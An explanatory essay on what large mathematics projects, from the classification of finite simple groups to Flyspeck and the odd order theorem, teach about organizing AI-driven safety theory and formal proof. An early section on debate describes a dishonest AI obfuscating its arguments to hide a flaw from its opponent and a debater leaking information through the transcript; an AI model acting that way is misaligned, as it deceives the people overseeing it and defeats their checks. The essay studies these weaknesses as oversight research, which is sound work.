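# What large mathematics projects teach about organizing AI-driven work on AI safety theory

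## What safety theory is, and why the organization of mathematics bears on it

AI safety theory is the part of AI safety research that deals in definitions, theorems and arguments. It aims to establish when people can rely on an AI system, or on a method of training or overseeing one. Most safety work is experimental. Researchers test a model, find a failure and fix it. Tests can expose failures but cannot rule out a whole class of them, which is the usual reason for wanting theory. RESI, a nonprofit institute founded by two cryptographers and a former OpenAI safety researcher, argues for theory from the history of encryption. For a long time people invented ciphers, broke them and patched them. Then researchers defined what "secure" should mean and built schemes that met the definition under explicit mathematical assumptions.

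Small groups have done most safety theory so far. Mathematicians, by contrast, have split proofs thousands of pages long among many people, and more recently among AI agents (models that work on a task over many steps, with tools such as a file editor and a proof checker). An organization that wants to put a lot of money and computing power into safety theory can look at how those projects went.

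### Three pieces of safety theory

Suppose an AI has written a change to a large program, and the change is too long for anyone to review line by line. In debate, an oversight method from 2018, a second AI looks for flaws and the first one responds. They narrow their dispute until it rests on one small fact, such as which version of a software library the company runs, and a human judge checks only that fact. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses this example and then addresses a known weakness of debate. A dishonest AI can split an easy question into parts so hard that its opponent cannot find the flawed one, even when both AIs know there is one.

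Their repair changes the rules. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to put a probability on each. The prover must then pick a subclaim and commit to the estimator's number being too high or too low, and if neither side can locate the flaw, the estimator wins. The theorem has two halves:

- An honest prover wins if it can split its claim into solvable parts in a "stable" way, so that small changes in the probabilities of the parts do not have large effects on the truth of the whole.
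- An honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, whether or not the split is stable, with computing effort comparable to its opponent's.

The protocol rejects some true claims because the only arguments for them are unstable. The definition of "stable" therefore matters a lot, and an earlier preprint got it wrong. It defined stability through conditional probabilities (the chance of one subclaim given others), which caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the six authors found the error and fixed it by using the probability of each subclaim taken alone. Even the corrected theorem has limited scope. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can stay honest, keep to the task and still use the transcript to disclose information it should not.

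Sometimes the main result in safety theory is a definition. People who worry about AI systems pursuing goals of their own would like to know which systems are agents in that sense. A theorist might propose that a system is an agent if it would behave differently once its actions had different effects. A falling rock fails this test, as it should. A trained neural network is harder to classify, because it may keep acting the same way when the effects of its actions change, but adapt if it is trained again. Whether it counts as an agent therefore depends on whether training is part of "the system", and every later theorem about agents depends on that choice. Anyone who wants to prove that an account of a network's inner workings explains its output has the same problem defining "explanation". Resolution, a new nonprofit that researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and the research group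 Timaeus set up to do safety theory at scale, suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

Safety theory also covers proofs about ordinary software, including the software around an AI system. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that such proofs could remove entire classes of vulnerabilities that AI agents might otherwise exploit. Each proof shows that a program meets a specification, a formal statement of what the program is supposed to do. The home page of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, gives a small example. A program searches a sorted list for a number by repeatedly halving the range, and a theorem guarantees that the number is absent whenever the program reports that it is. The proof applies to every sorted list, whereas testing would check only a sample.

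It also covers less than a reader might assume. A program that always answered "found it, at position zero" would meet the same specification, because the specification constrains only the answer "not there". A proof about code is also not enough to show that a system is safe. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) lists what the proof depends on besides its logic: the chosen property, a model of the program, assumptions, and a match between the formal version and the system people run.

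### How a computer checks a proof

A proof in a mathematics journal gives enough detail to convince an expert, who supplies the routine steps. A formal proof includes every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales 2026) defines it as a proof that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This involves so many steps that it needs a computer. *Formalizing mathematics today* (Buzzard 2026) describes formalization as translation from human language into the language of a proof assistant, the program in which people write and check formal proofs. Lean is the most widely used proof assistant among mathematicians.

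Proof assistants are large programs and have bugs, so their designers put the final check in a small part called the kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that every proof has to pass the kernel, so a reader need not trust whoever or whatever wrote the proof. The kernel can have bugs too. In 2026, as AI models became good at finding them, people discovered several within a short time in Lean and other proof assistants. The standing advice is to also export a proof and run it through several independently written checkers.

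Formalizers build on a library of definitions and theorems that others have already checked, so they don't have to start from the axioms each time. The main library for Lean is Mathlib, which has more than a million lines. According to *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025), the part on manifolds must work with the parts on groups and algebraic geometry, without clashing names or incompatible conventions. Maintainers, who have the authority to accept, reject or restructure contributions, are responsible for keeping the parts compatible.

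Euclid's theorem that there is no largest prime has a proof short enough to show all its parts. The version on Lean's home page derives the theorem from three lemmas, or auxiliary results.

| Item | Meaning | Relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Prime | A number above 1 that no smaller number above 1 divides | |
| Factorial, n! | The product 1 × 2 × … × n | |
| Lemma A | Every number above 1 has a prime factor | Prime |
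| Lemma B | n! is greater than 0 | Factorial |
| Lemma C | Every number from 1 to n divides n! | Factorial |
| Theorem | For every n there is a prime larger than n | Prime, Factorial, Lemmas A, B and C |

For any n, the number n! + 1 is larger than 1 by Lemma B, so it has a prime factor p by Lemma A. If p were n or smaller, it would also divide n! by Lemma C. It would then divide their difference, which is 1, but no prime divides 1. So p is larger than n.

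Drawing the right-hand column as arrows gives a dependency graph, which records what relies on what and has no loops. The graph lets people work separately. Once everyone has agreed on the six statements, three strangers can prove the three lemmas while a fourth proves the theorem. The fourth person uses placeholders for the missing proofs, which in Lean means typing `sorry` where each proof should go. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) demonstrates this with the statement that 2 equals 2, where `sorry` closes the goal and would close any other.

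The graph also limits how many results a change can break. *Why formalize mathematics?* (Massot, 2021) describes a common mistake in pen-and-paper mathematics, in which an author changes a definition to fix Lemma 12 and does not notice that Lemma 1 no longer holds. In this graph, a new definition of "prime" would put Lemma A and the theorem in doubt, but not Lemmas B and C, and the computer can recheck all of it at once.

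A placeholder can hide a false lemma. Suppose someone carelessly states Lemma C as "every number up to n divides n!". In Lean the counting numbers start at 0, and 0 divides only itself, so the lemma is false. Yet while a `sorry` stands in for its proof, Lean still accepts the proof of the theorem that relies on it. The software reports the gap, as Massot notes, but the report does not show whether the gap can be filled.

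### A statement can compile and still be wrong

The formal statement of a formal proof is the sentence it proves, together with the definitions that sentence uses. A statement is faithful if it means what its authors and readers take it to mean. Lean cannot test whether a statement is faithful, and compiling a statement without a proof shows only that it is well-formed.

Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This version compiles but is false, again because of zero (0³ + 0³ = 0³). Errors of this sort tend to get noticed eventually, since nobody will find a proof that Lean's kernel accepts.

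A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. The theorem about primes, in Lean's notation, amounts to

`∀ n, ∃ p, p > n ∧ IsPrime p`

or "for every n there is a p that is larger than n and prime". Replace "and" with "implies":

`∀ n, ∃ p, p > n → IsPrime p`

Now it is enough to find a p such that *if* p is larger than n, then p is prime. Zero works because it is never larger than n, so the condition never applies. This statement compiles, has a one-line proof and passes every checker, but it contains no information about primes. Only a reader who knows what the theorem was meant to be will notice the error.

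A statement that short takes seconds to read. Avigad (2023), in *Mathematics and the formal turn*, distinguishes such elementary cases from theorems that build on complex machinery, where someone has to audit the definitions as well. At the time of Xena's post, stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, in Lean needed more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. Machine translation does not yet remove the problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, found that translations from ordinary into formal language were mostly well-formed but often wrong in meaning, so any proof resting on them risks false assurance.

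The mistake in the debate preprint also involved a definition. A proof assistant would presumably have rejected the original proof, but it could not have shown which notion of stability suits arguments that people judge.

### Proof is getting cheap

In 2021 Massot wrote that formalization was too slow for anyone to expect a formal proof with every paper. But in August 2026 AI agents at Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with 29,511 theorems and 13 million lines of code. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines, and a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). No human team could write at that pace, so choosing what to prove, stating it faithfully and keeping it usable now take up a larger share of the work. Of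 the roughly 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main theorem, by Xena's count (OpenAI had not claimed that it did). In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) judge that the Fermat code probably has little continuing value, because nobody seriously doubted the theorem and a formal proof is not worth much if no one uses it.

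Funding for safety theory has arrived at the same time. Resolution has announced a $160 million grant and expects most of its impact to come from automated research. Its founders want theory partly because automated research can produce a lot of apparent progress, and proof is one of the better ways to tell which of it is real. That seems right for errors of reasoning, but a proof can be correct even when the theorem doesn't address the intended problem.

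Safety theory is at a disadvantage here compared with mathematics, because much of it still lacks agreed statements to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem had an agreed statement for centuries before it had a proof. Safety theory's theorems also rest on assumptions about training that real neural networks may not satisfy. Resolution accepts this and says that another experiment could add confidence even after a formal proof. Mathematicians' ways of dividing and checking work will probably transfer more easily than their ways of deciding what is worth stating.

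### Four questions for any large proof project

1. **Who does which part?** Someone has to choose the target, write the definitions, prove the lemmas and read the final statement with a suspicious eye. One person can do all of that for Euclid's theorem. A larger project might give the lemmas to AI agents and keep the definitions for people, or let the agents write both.

2. **How do people record what depends on what?** The record may live in a few experts' memories, in the citations of published papers, or in a graph that a computer keeps up to date. In Anthropic's Fermat project the unit of work was a single theorem statement, which agents posted as a node in a shared graph.

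3. **Who maintains the result?** Proof assistants and libraries change, and old proofs stop compiling unless someone repairs them. Safety theory has a second source of decay, since the AI systems that a theorem describes change as well.

4. **What counts as done?** A project needs an acceptance test, an agreed check that a result must pass before anyone calls it finished. For the debate theorem the test could be that the proof compiles. It could be that specialists accept the definition of stability. Or it could be evidence that the arguments real models give are stable in that sense, which no proof checker can supply.

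## 1954 to 2004: a hundred mathematicians classify the finite simple groups

The classification of the finite simple groups is widely considered the longest proof that people have written. According to *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), by the AI mathematics company Axiom, about 100 mathematicians wrote it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. They had no software to record which results relied on which, and they organized the work mostly by custom. We can now judge how well that worked, because in October 2026 Axiom released a formal proof of the whole theorem and an account of the errors its AI agents encountered in the published papers.

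### What the theorem lists

A group is a collection of transformations in which doing one after another always gives a member of the collection, and each member has an inverse in the collection that undoes it. For example, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. There are 24 because any of the 6 faces can end up on top, in any of 4 orientations. Finite groups break down into simple groups, which do not break down any further, much as whole numbers break down into primes. But while a set of primes multiplies to only one number, the same simple groups can combine into many different groups. Solomon (2018), in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, mentions that there are billions of groups with 1,024 elements, all made from ten copies of the group with two elements.

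The theorem is a complete list of the pieces. Every finite simple group is one of these:

- a cyclic group of prime order, such as the five rotations of a regular pentagon
- an alternating group, which contains half of the possible rearrangements of five or more symbols (the smallest has 60 elements)
- a member of one of 16 infinite families "of Lie type", which are roughly groups of matrices over finite number systems
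- one of 26 "sporadic" groups that fit no family, the largest of which, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements

Most of the difficulty lies in proving that the list of groups is complete. Mathematicians knew five sporadic groups from the nineteenth century and found the other 21 in about ten years starting in 1965, so during that time they were trying to prove a list complete while it was still growing. Solomon (1995), in *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification*, calls this period a gold rush and notes that people often predicted a group years before anyone could confirm that it existed. For example, mathematicians predicted the Monster in 1973 and constructed it in 1980.

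### How they divided the work

The programme started with Richard Brauer's address to the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1954, in which he proposed identifying simple groups by studying the centralizers of their involutions. An involution is an element that cancels out when applied twice, and its centralizer is the set of all elements that commute with it.

Matrices show why this helps. A diagonal matrix t whose entries are some 1s followed by some −1s is an involution, because its square is the identity. A matrix commutes with t exactly when it splits into two blocks, one for the 1s and one for the −1s. The centralizer of t is therefore a pair of smaller matrix groups, and someone who recognizes them has a good chance of working out which large group they came from.

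Brauer's approach doesn't work for a group that has no involutions. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved, in 255 pages, that every non-cyclic finite simple group has an even number of elements, a result known as the odd order theorem. Any group with an even number of elements contains an involution, so Brauer's approach had a starting point for all of these groups.

A shared assumption also made it possible to divide the work. If the list of simple groups were incomplete, there would be a smallest missing group. Any simple group that appeared as a piece of one of its proper subgroups would be smaller, so it would already be on the list. Each author could assume this about the group under study and work on one case without waiting for the others. But every case then depended on the current list. *The Classification*, an online history, explains that when someone discovered a new sporadic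 group, mathematicians had to check whether it could occur inside any group still unknown.

They sorted the cases into four boxes, by whether the unknown group resembled matrices over a number system of odd or even size, and by whether those matrices were small or large. The boxes needed definitions that could apply to a group known only to be simple, and the choice of definition determined how much work fell on each side. Solomon writes that under the first definition of "even", one badly behaved subgroup, however small, classed a group as odd, so the people working on odd groups had to deal with many that didn't belong there. A later definition depended only on the larger subgroups of the relevant type.

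By 1972 enough was in place for Daniel Gorenstein to set out 16 steps that would finish the classification, which he did at a series of seminars in Chicago. Plus Magazine describes Gorenstein as the coach of the effort. That seems about right, because cases were allocated informally, and he kept track of what was left and encouraged people to take it on. Within a few years Michael Aschbacher had begun to find shortcuts past many of the planned steps. A loose arrangement could easily adapt to this. If sixteen teams had each been assigned a fixed step, several would presumably have kept working on steps that were no longer needed.

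### A finished theorem with an unfinished case

In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, Gorenstein (1978) told the same congress a generation later that the classification was nearly complete. The proof would fill at least 5,000 journal pages, perhaps 80% of which already existed in print or as preprints. He admitted that one does not normally announce a theorem as "almost proved".

Even the people involved find it hard to date the completion of the classification. Aschbacher, in *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, placed it sometime in the summer of 1980 and credited the last piece to Ronald Solomon, but added the qualification "To the extent that I can reconstruct things". At least a thousand pages had yet to appear in print. Gorenstein declared the classification complete in 1983.

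One of the four boxes was not actually finished. In a number system of even size, −1 equals 1, so the matrix t above is the identity and the argument about blocks fails. People who worked on even groups instead used elements of odd prime order, such as order 3. That method needs three independent commuting elements of the same odd prime order in at least one of the subgroups that matter. The quasithin groups are the even groups in which none of those subgroups contains three such elements.

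Geoff Mason announced a classification of the quasithin groups in about 1980 but never published it. According to Aschbacher's *Quasithin Groups*, a few people had copies of a large manuscript, but Mason had sent it out slowly, section by section, and it took many years before anyone realized that it was incomplete. By then Aschbacher, who had read the manuscript only superficially, had written a continuation that began where it stopped and assumed the results Mason claimed. Only people who had tried to read to the end knew about the gap, which would have appeared as a visible `sorry` in a Lean project.

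Aschbacher and Stephen Smith began a new and more general treatment in January 1996 and published it in 2004, in two volumes totaling 1,221 pages. In an *Afterword* to an earlier history of the classification, Solomon (2018) recalls predicting in print that the work would appear in 2001 or 2002. The number theorist Serge Lang telephoned to object that nobody may say a theorem will be proved until it has been.

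Mathematicians had been using the classification all along. *The Status of the Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* (Aschbacher, 2004) describes the usual method, which is to reduce a question about finite groups to one about simple groups and then go through the list. By 2004 this had settled virtually all the major problems in finite group theory that were open before 1980. If the quasithin case had contained an unknown group, mathematicians would have had to recheck every one of those arguments, and nobody kept a record of them. Mathematicians could sometimes remove a proof's dependence on the classification. Andrew Chermak used the classification to prove a theorem about a related kind of structure, and George Glauberman and Justin Lynd later showed how to prove the theorem without it.

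### Writing the proof again

In 1981, before the announcement that the proof was complete, Gorenstein and Richard Lyons decided to rewrite it. Solomon joined them in 1982. They wanted a new version because the argument was scattered across hundreds of articles, some of which cited articles that had never appeared. Authors also relied on "well-known" results whose proofs, as Aschbacher points out, were sometimes not in the literature. The new version, usually called the second-generation proof, would be in one place and rely on a short, explicit list of background results.

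This work does on paper what a dependency graph does, and it has been slow. Gorenstein died in 1992. Six volumes appeared between 1994 and 2005 and a seventh in 2018, when Solomon hoped to finish all twelve by 2023. *Highlights from the Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* (2023), the abstract of a talk by Solomon, reported that eight had been published and a ninth submitted, and described the state of the proof in 2004 as a "first draft". The revision has taken longer than the original work, which took about thirty years.

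Two of the difficulties would look familiar to anyone who runs a large software project:

- **A mismatch at a boundary.** The plan in Volume 1 assumed that someone would solve a slightly wider version of the quasithin problem. Aschbacher and Smith, who already had an enormous task, kept essentially to the original version. That left a strip of cases between their theorem and the rest of the series, and in 2018 Solomon thought that the finishing date depended mostly on it.
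- **The danger of a circle.** For the same strip of cases, Solomon wanted a certain fact about finite groups. A published theorem already implied it, but the proof of that theorem uses the classification, so the authors of a new proof of the classification could not cite it. They had to notice this themselves.

The new volumes have also needed corrections. A list by Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues, last updated in 2022, names some twenty people who found errors. Other groups have been working on different proofs of large parts of the theorem. Solomon calls this a belt-and-suspenders approach and justifies it by the number of results that rely on the classification. The exception was the odd order theorem, which had only one proof, though a team later checked it by computer.

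### What the machine check found

In *The state of finite simple groups*, an online discussion that Peiran Wu started in 2024, Kevin Buzzard thought the classification was so long that it would be hopeless for people to formalize it, and suggested it as a challenge for AI. Two years later Axiom's agents formalized it in 24 days, working from the first-generation proof. They logged hundreds of anomalies in the published texts, most of them misprints, errors in tables or missing hypotheses. Axiom counts 34 as noteworthy deviations from the published record that it had to resolve, about one for every 440 pages of the original proof.

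The Chinese technology press gives the most detailed account of individual errors. 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026) describes one in the quasithin volumes, where a lemma states that two quantities are equal. The agents found a group for which one of them is 1 but the equation needs it to be 2. Weakening the equation to an inequality makes the lemma true. But a later step had used the equation, so the team had to extend an earlier argument to cover the cases that the weaker lemma no longer handled.

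The most serious error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which determines which groups can be unbalanced. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook 2026) defines this term using O(G), the largest normal subgroup of G with an odd number of elements (a normal subgroup is one by which a group can be split into smaller factors). G is unbalanced if it has an involution t such that O of the centralizer of t does not lie inside O(G). The classification depends on the theorem for drawing conclusions about a whole group from the centralizers of its involutions.

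Axiom had chosen a 1986 proof by John Walter. Walter assumed that when an involution acts on a group in a particular family, the simple group that appears inside the involution's centralizer also belongs to that family. The agents found a counterexample in PSL₂(49), a group of 2-by-2 matrices over the number system with 49 elements. Raising every matrix entry to the 7th power is an involution, because doing it twice raises the entries to the 49th power, which changes nothing in this system. The entries it leaves unchanged form the system with 7 elements, so the simple group that appears is PSL₂(7). Walter's family excludes PSL₂(7) because 7 is a Mersenne prime (a prime one less than a power of 2).

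The Unbalanced Group Theorem was still true, but this proof of it did not work. Axiom consulted Lyons and Solomon rather than turn to the second-generation volumes, which would have brought in many new dependencies (虎嗅网, *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩*, 2026). Following an idea that Solomon had published in 1976, the agents proved a new result, "Preservation of simple tops", which filled the hole. Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter argument that uses first-generation methods and does not need the new result.

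A smaller project at Tsinghua University gives some idea of how much the experts had kept in their heads. By August 2026 it had formalized four early theorems of the classification, including the odd order theorem, from 15 books and papers. 韩 (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that the formal proof of the last of the four contains 30,298 statements with 186,187 dependencies between them, the longest chain being 458 steps long. The project also had to reconcile two classic sources that used conflicting definitions.

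So the experts who had accepted the classification since about 1980 were right about the theorem, though they were wrong about parts of the written proof. It lacked 1,221 pages that were completed only later, and a key paper contained a false step. The experts were probably not just lucky. The literature often contained more than one way to prove a result, as it did for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, so a result could still have support when one proof failed. Mathematicians had also spent decades applying the list to other problems, where a missing group might well have caused visible trouble.

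It would be a mistake to generalize much from this, since few theorems get so much use. 虎嗅网 describes the experience of Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medalist who found in 1999–2000 that a key lemma in his own earlier work was wrong and could not be saved as stated. In 2013, fifteen years after someone proposed a counterexample, he confirmed that a result of his from 1989 was also false. Expert consensus seems to be good evidence for a theorem that many people rely on, but much weaker evidence that any particular published proof works. An organization whose agents reuse lemmas from the middle of old papers needs the particular proofs to work. It also helps if the experts are still around to consult. Safety theory has far fewer experts per result, and most of its theorems have had no comparable use.

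### Thurston on what a proof is for

The geometer William Thurston argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that mathematical knowledge is held mainly by the community of mathematicians, and that written documents only support it. He was at first suspicious of a field in which some published theorems were generally known to be false, but people could supply an explanation or a proof when asked. In his view, mathematicians are not very good at checking that a proof is formally correct, but quite good at sensing where an argument is weak. The misprints and missing hypotheses in the classification fit that description well. Walter's error fits it less well, because it was a real weakness in an argument and it lasted forty years.

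The essay is best known for two stories about Thurston's own career. The first concerns foliations, an area of geometry in which Thurston, starting as a graduate student, quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising each other not to go into it because Thurston was cleaning it out. Graduate students stopped studying it, although plenty of good questions remained. Thurston blames this partly on his papers, which were very hard to learn from because they relied on background that few readers shared. He also says he wrongly assumed that his colleagues mainly wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject themselves and have theorems of their own to prove.

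Thurston handled three-dimensional spaces differently. He had proved a large part of what became known as the geometrization conjecture, which describes the geometric structure of all such spaces, but at first almost nobody else had the background to follow the proof. In his words, "the infrastructure was in my head, not in the mathematical community". So he wrote notes that tried to convey how he actually thought, and every couple of months sent them to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Readers ran seminars on the notes and wrote back that a single passage had taken three weeks to work out. At a summer workshop in 1980, he found he could explain some parts of the proof to topologists in two minutes but would need an hour for analysts, and the reverse was true for other parts. Many mathematicians entered this field, and some thirty years after Thurston set out his vision for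 it, Quanta Magazine's *Getting Into Shapes* reported a proof that marked the end of an era in the field.

Thurston had a personal stake in the debate. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that readers often forget what prompted his essay. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticized speculative mathematics and used his work on geometrization as an example, describing it as a grand insight with "beautiful but insufficient hints" and no fully published proof. In their *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, they granted that Thurston had identified real weaknesses in how mathematicians communicate. But they thought that a mathematician of such extraordinary power should be careful about generalizing from personal experience to what others need. The quasithin case supports their view, since an announcement and a privately circulated manuscript misled the field for years.

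Their objection doesn't apply to foliations, though. Thurston had published the most important of those theorems in respectable papers, and people left the field anyway. If AI agents started to produce correct safety theorems faster than anyone could learn from them, researchers might well stay away for the same reasons, leaving few people who could tell whether the theorems were about the right thing.

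## 1998 to 2014: small expert teams check long proofs by computer

For most of the classification's history, mathematicians accepted a proof once enough experts had read it. Between 2003 and 2014, two teams of specialists each used a computer to check every step of a long proof. Thomas Hales's team checked a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about packing balls. Georges Gonthier's team checked a proof of the odd order theorem, the 1963 result that made the classification possible. The teams organized their work differently, and Gonthier's produced a much more reusable library.

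### A proof that exhausted its referees

Johannes Kepler asserted in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than a pyramid of cannonballs, which fills π/√18 of it, or about 74%. Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. It had about 300 pages of text and depended on over 50,000 lines of code from Hales and 137,000 from Ferguson (much of it copied from one place to another). *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) describes thousands of program runs over four years, some of them hard to find in the posted code without the authors' help.

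Twelve referees reviewed the proof of the Kepler conjecture. According to Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, they worked for years, became exhausted and quit. Every assertion they had tested was essentially correct, and they were strongly convinced that the approach worked. But the proof relied on many inequalities with little structure, so it was hard for people to check every step. The full proof was published in 2006 without being completely certified.

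By then Hales had decided to bypass the referees. In January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to write a formal proof of the conjecture (the name expands FPK, for "Formal Proof of Kepler").

### Four parts for different people

The proof first cuts space into cells to show that, in any packing denser than the pyramid, some ball would have too many close neighbors. For balls of radius 1, it gives each neighbor a weight based on the distance between its center and that of the central ball. The weight is 1 if the balls touch, so that their centers are 2 apart, and it falls steadily to 0 as the distance grows to 2.52. In the pyramid, every ball touches twelve others, and the weights add up to 12. In a denser packing, the weights around some ball would add up to more than 12.

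The proof then represents that ball's neighbors as a graph, with a node for each neighbor. The graph would have to be "tame", meaning that it meets a long list of conditions that only finitely many graphs satisfy. The rest of the proof goes through those graphs and shows that no real arrangement of balls with any of them is a counterexample.

*A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) divides the formal proof into four parts. The names below come from the paper and from the credits in the announcement that Flyspeck posted when the project ended.

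| Part | Main contributors | Proof assistant | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text | A group in Hanoi, Hales's group in Pittsburgh, and John Harrison (libraries) | HOL Light | About 5 hours |
| The list of 18,762 graphs | Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow in Munich | Isabelle | A few hours |
| 43,078 linear programs | Steven Obua, then Alexey Solovyev | HOL Light, after a start in Isabelle | About 15 hours |
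| Nearly 1,000 nonlinear inequalities | Solovyev, after work by Roland Zumkeller and others | HOL Light, after a start in Coq | About 5,000 processor-hours |

A linear program tests whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution. The conditions on the balls are not linear, so the team replaced them with weaker ones that are. Hales and colleagues give a small example with the conditions x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. Replacing x² with y, and keeping only the fact that y ≥ 4, gives the linear conditions x + y ≤ 3, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 4. These have no solution, because the last two make x + y at least 6. For about half of the graphs, the weaker conditions did have a solution, so the software had to split the problem into cases and try again.

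The nonlinear inequalities must hold at every point of a box with up to six dimensions. A computer cannot check every point, but it can calculate with whole intervals. For example, when x is between 1 and 2, arctan x stays between 0.78 and 1.11, so x − arctan x lies between −0.11 and 1.22. Because that range includes negative values, it does not prove that x − arctan x is positive, but halving the interval and repeating the calculation on each half does. In six dimensions, halving every side once gives 64 boxes, and some inequalities would need an enormous number. Solovyev's method also used the slope of the function, which in this example gives bounds of 0.108 and 0.927 without dividing the interval.

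In 2009 the team estimated that Flyspeck would take twenty work-years and was about half done. The project finished on August 10, 2014, and Hales still puts the total at about twenty work-years. The forecast was very good, even though the team had barely begun formalizing the text at the time.

### The joints were the weak points

Flyspeck could use people on three continents because, as Hales explains, the definitions and the statements of the lemmas served as a specification for the project. Anyone could contribute by formally proving one of those statements, by any method. Hales wrote a book, *Dense Sphere Packings*, as a blueprint. He kept the chapters as independent as possible and broke long proofs into short lemmas. Each lemma had a random seven-letter code, such as OUIJTWY, which stayed the same in the book and the formal proof when the numbering changed. Keeping the two versions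 aligned still took considerable effort.

The parts then had to fit together, and this caused trouble in several places:

- **Between computers.** The team cut the inequalities into more than 23,000 pieces and checked them in parallel. HOL Light does not let one session take a theorem from another on trust, so the team built a modified version that did. It accepted a theorem only if a digital fingerprint matched, and the fingerprint covered the statement and every definition behind it, all the way back to the kernel.
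- **Between proof assistants.** The list of graphs existed as a theorem only in Isabelle. Somebody translated its statement into HOL Light by hand, and the HOL Light proof assumes it. A tool for importing such results existed, but nobody had maintained it, and the Isabelle proof ran code in a way that HOL Light's kernel does not allow. Hales calls the hand translation the weakest link in the project.
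- **Between definitions.** In Munich a "planar" graph was any graph that a certain drawing algorithm could produce. The HOL Light library defined planarity through Euler's formula, which relates the numbers of corners, edges and faces. Someone had to prove how the two notions relate. The project also ended up with three libraries for lists, which differed in small ways.

An exact statement at each boundary was needed but not enough, because two teams can each prove an exact statement about "planar graphs" and mean different things by the term. The fingerprint check guards against this automatically, but when results move from one proof assistant to another, a person has to check that the meanings match.

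The team took similar care in wording the final theorem. The theorem is that for every packing there is a constant c such that a container of radius r, for any r of at least 1, holds at most πr³/√18 + cr² ball centers. The container has r³ times the volume of one ball, so dividing by r³ gives a density bound of π/√18 + c/r, and c/r approaches zero as the container grows. Because this wording let the team avoid defining density or volume, a reader has fewer definitions to check. An appendix to the paper proves that the remaining definitions, such as those of π and distance, behave as expected.

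Computer-checked proofs still needed referees. In *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales, Adams and colleagues (2017) thank anonymous referees for rerunning the proof scripts, and the paper was accepted two years after submission. But only a small part of an auditor's job now needed a specialist in geometry, and the rest needed someone who knew the proof assistants and was willing to assume bad intent.

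### Most of the work was rewriting

Hales and colleagues corrected hundreds of small errors. The most significant one was in the "main estimate", the hardest part of the text, where the original proof had skipped part of an argument. It was found in the late 2000s during preparation of the blueprint, when formalization of the text was still at an early stage. Much of the benefit of formalization may come from having to write out every step without leaving gaps for the reader to fill, and a project can get some of that benefit before it has any formal proofs.

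The formal check also uncovered a bug in the Java program that had generated the list of graphs. The faulty lines never ran in the original proof, so its list was complete, but the bug left two graphs out of an early draft of the blueprint.

The team verified a heavily revised version of the 1998 proof. While Hales was revising the text for formalization, it grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal published a simpler way of dividing space, and Hales rebuilt the proof around it. Every week he asked himself whether improving the mathematics or formalizing the existing version would help more, and until shortly before the end his answer was to improve the mathematics. Hales attributes this partly to the proof being new and not having had the usual review. Most safety theory is in the same position, so a formalization team should probably expect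 the theorems to change while it works on them.

### Gonthier's team builds the library first

In 2005 Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four color theorem, which says that four colors are enough for any map. His colleague Tassi (2011) writes in *Formal proofs and proof languages* that mathematicians were not impressed, and that when the group asked what would impress them, the answer was the odd order theorem.

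Few people doubted that theorem. Gonthier told Knies, in *Theorem Proof Gains Acclaim*, that the main purpose of formalizing it was to learn how to build many mathematical theories and make them fit together, and that a proof that seemed out of reach would show whether this had worked. His team first thought he had delusions of grandeur. They started in May 2006 and worked almost full-time, according to a seminar notice from Digiteo (2013), and Gonthier announced by email on September 20, 2012 that they had finished.

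The team used Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq, and followed two books that simplify the original proof. *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem*, by Gonthier, Asperti and colleagues, gives the size of the result, which the table compares with Flyspeck's.

| | Flyspeck | Odd order theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 2003 to 2014 | 2006 to 2012 |
| Authors of the main paper | 22 | 15 |
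| Lines of formal proof | About 500,000 | More than 150,000 |
| Source | About 300 pages, rewritten during the project | About 250 pages, already published |
| Contents | The text and three large computations | About 4,000 definitions and 13,000 theorems |

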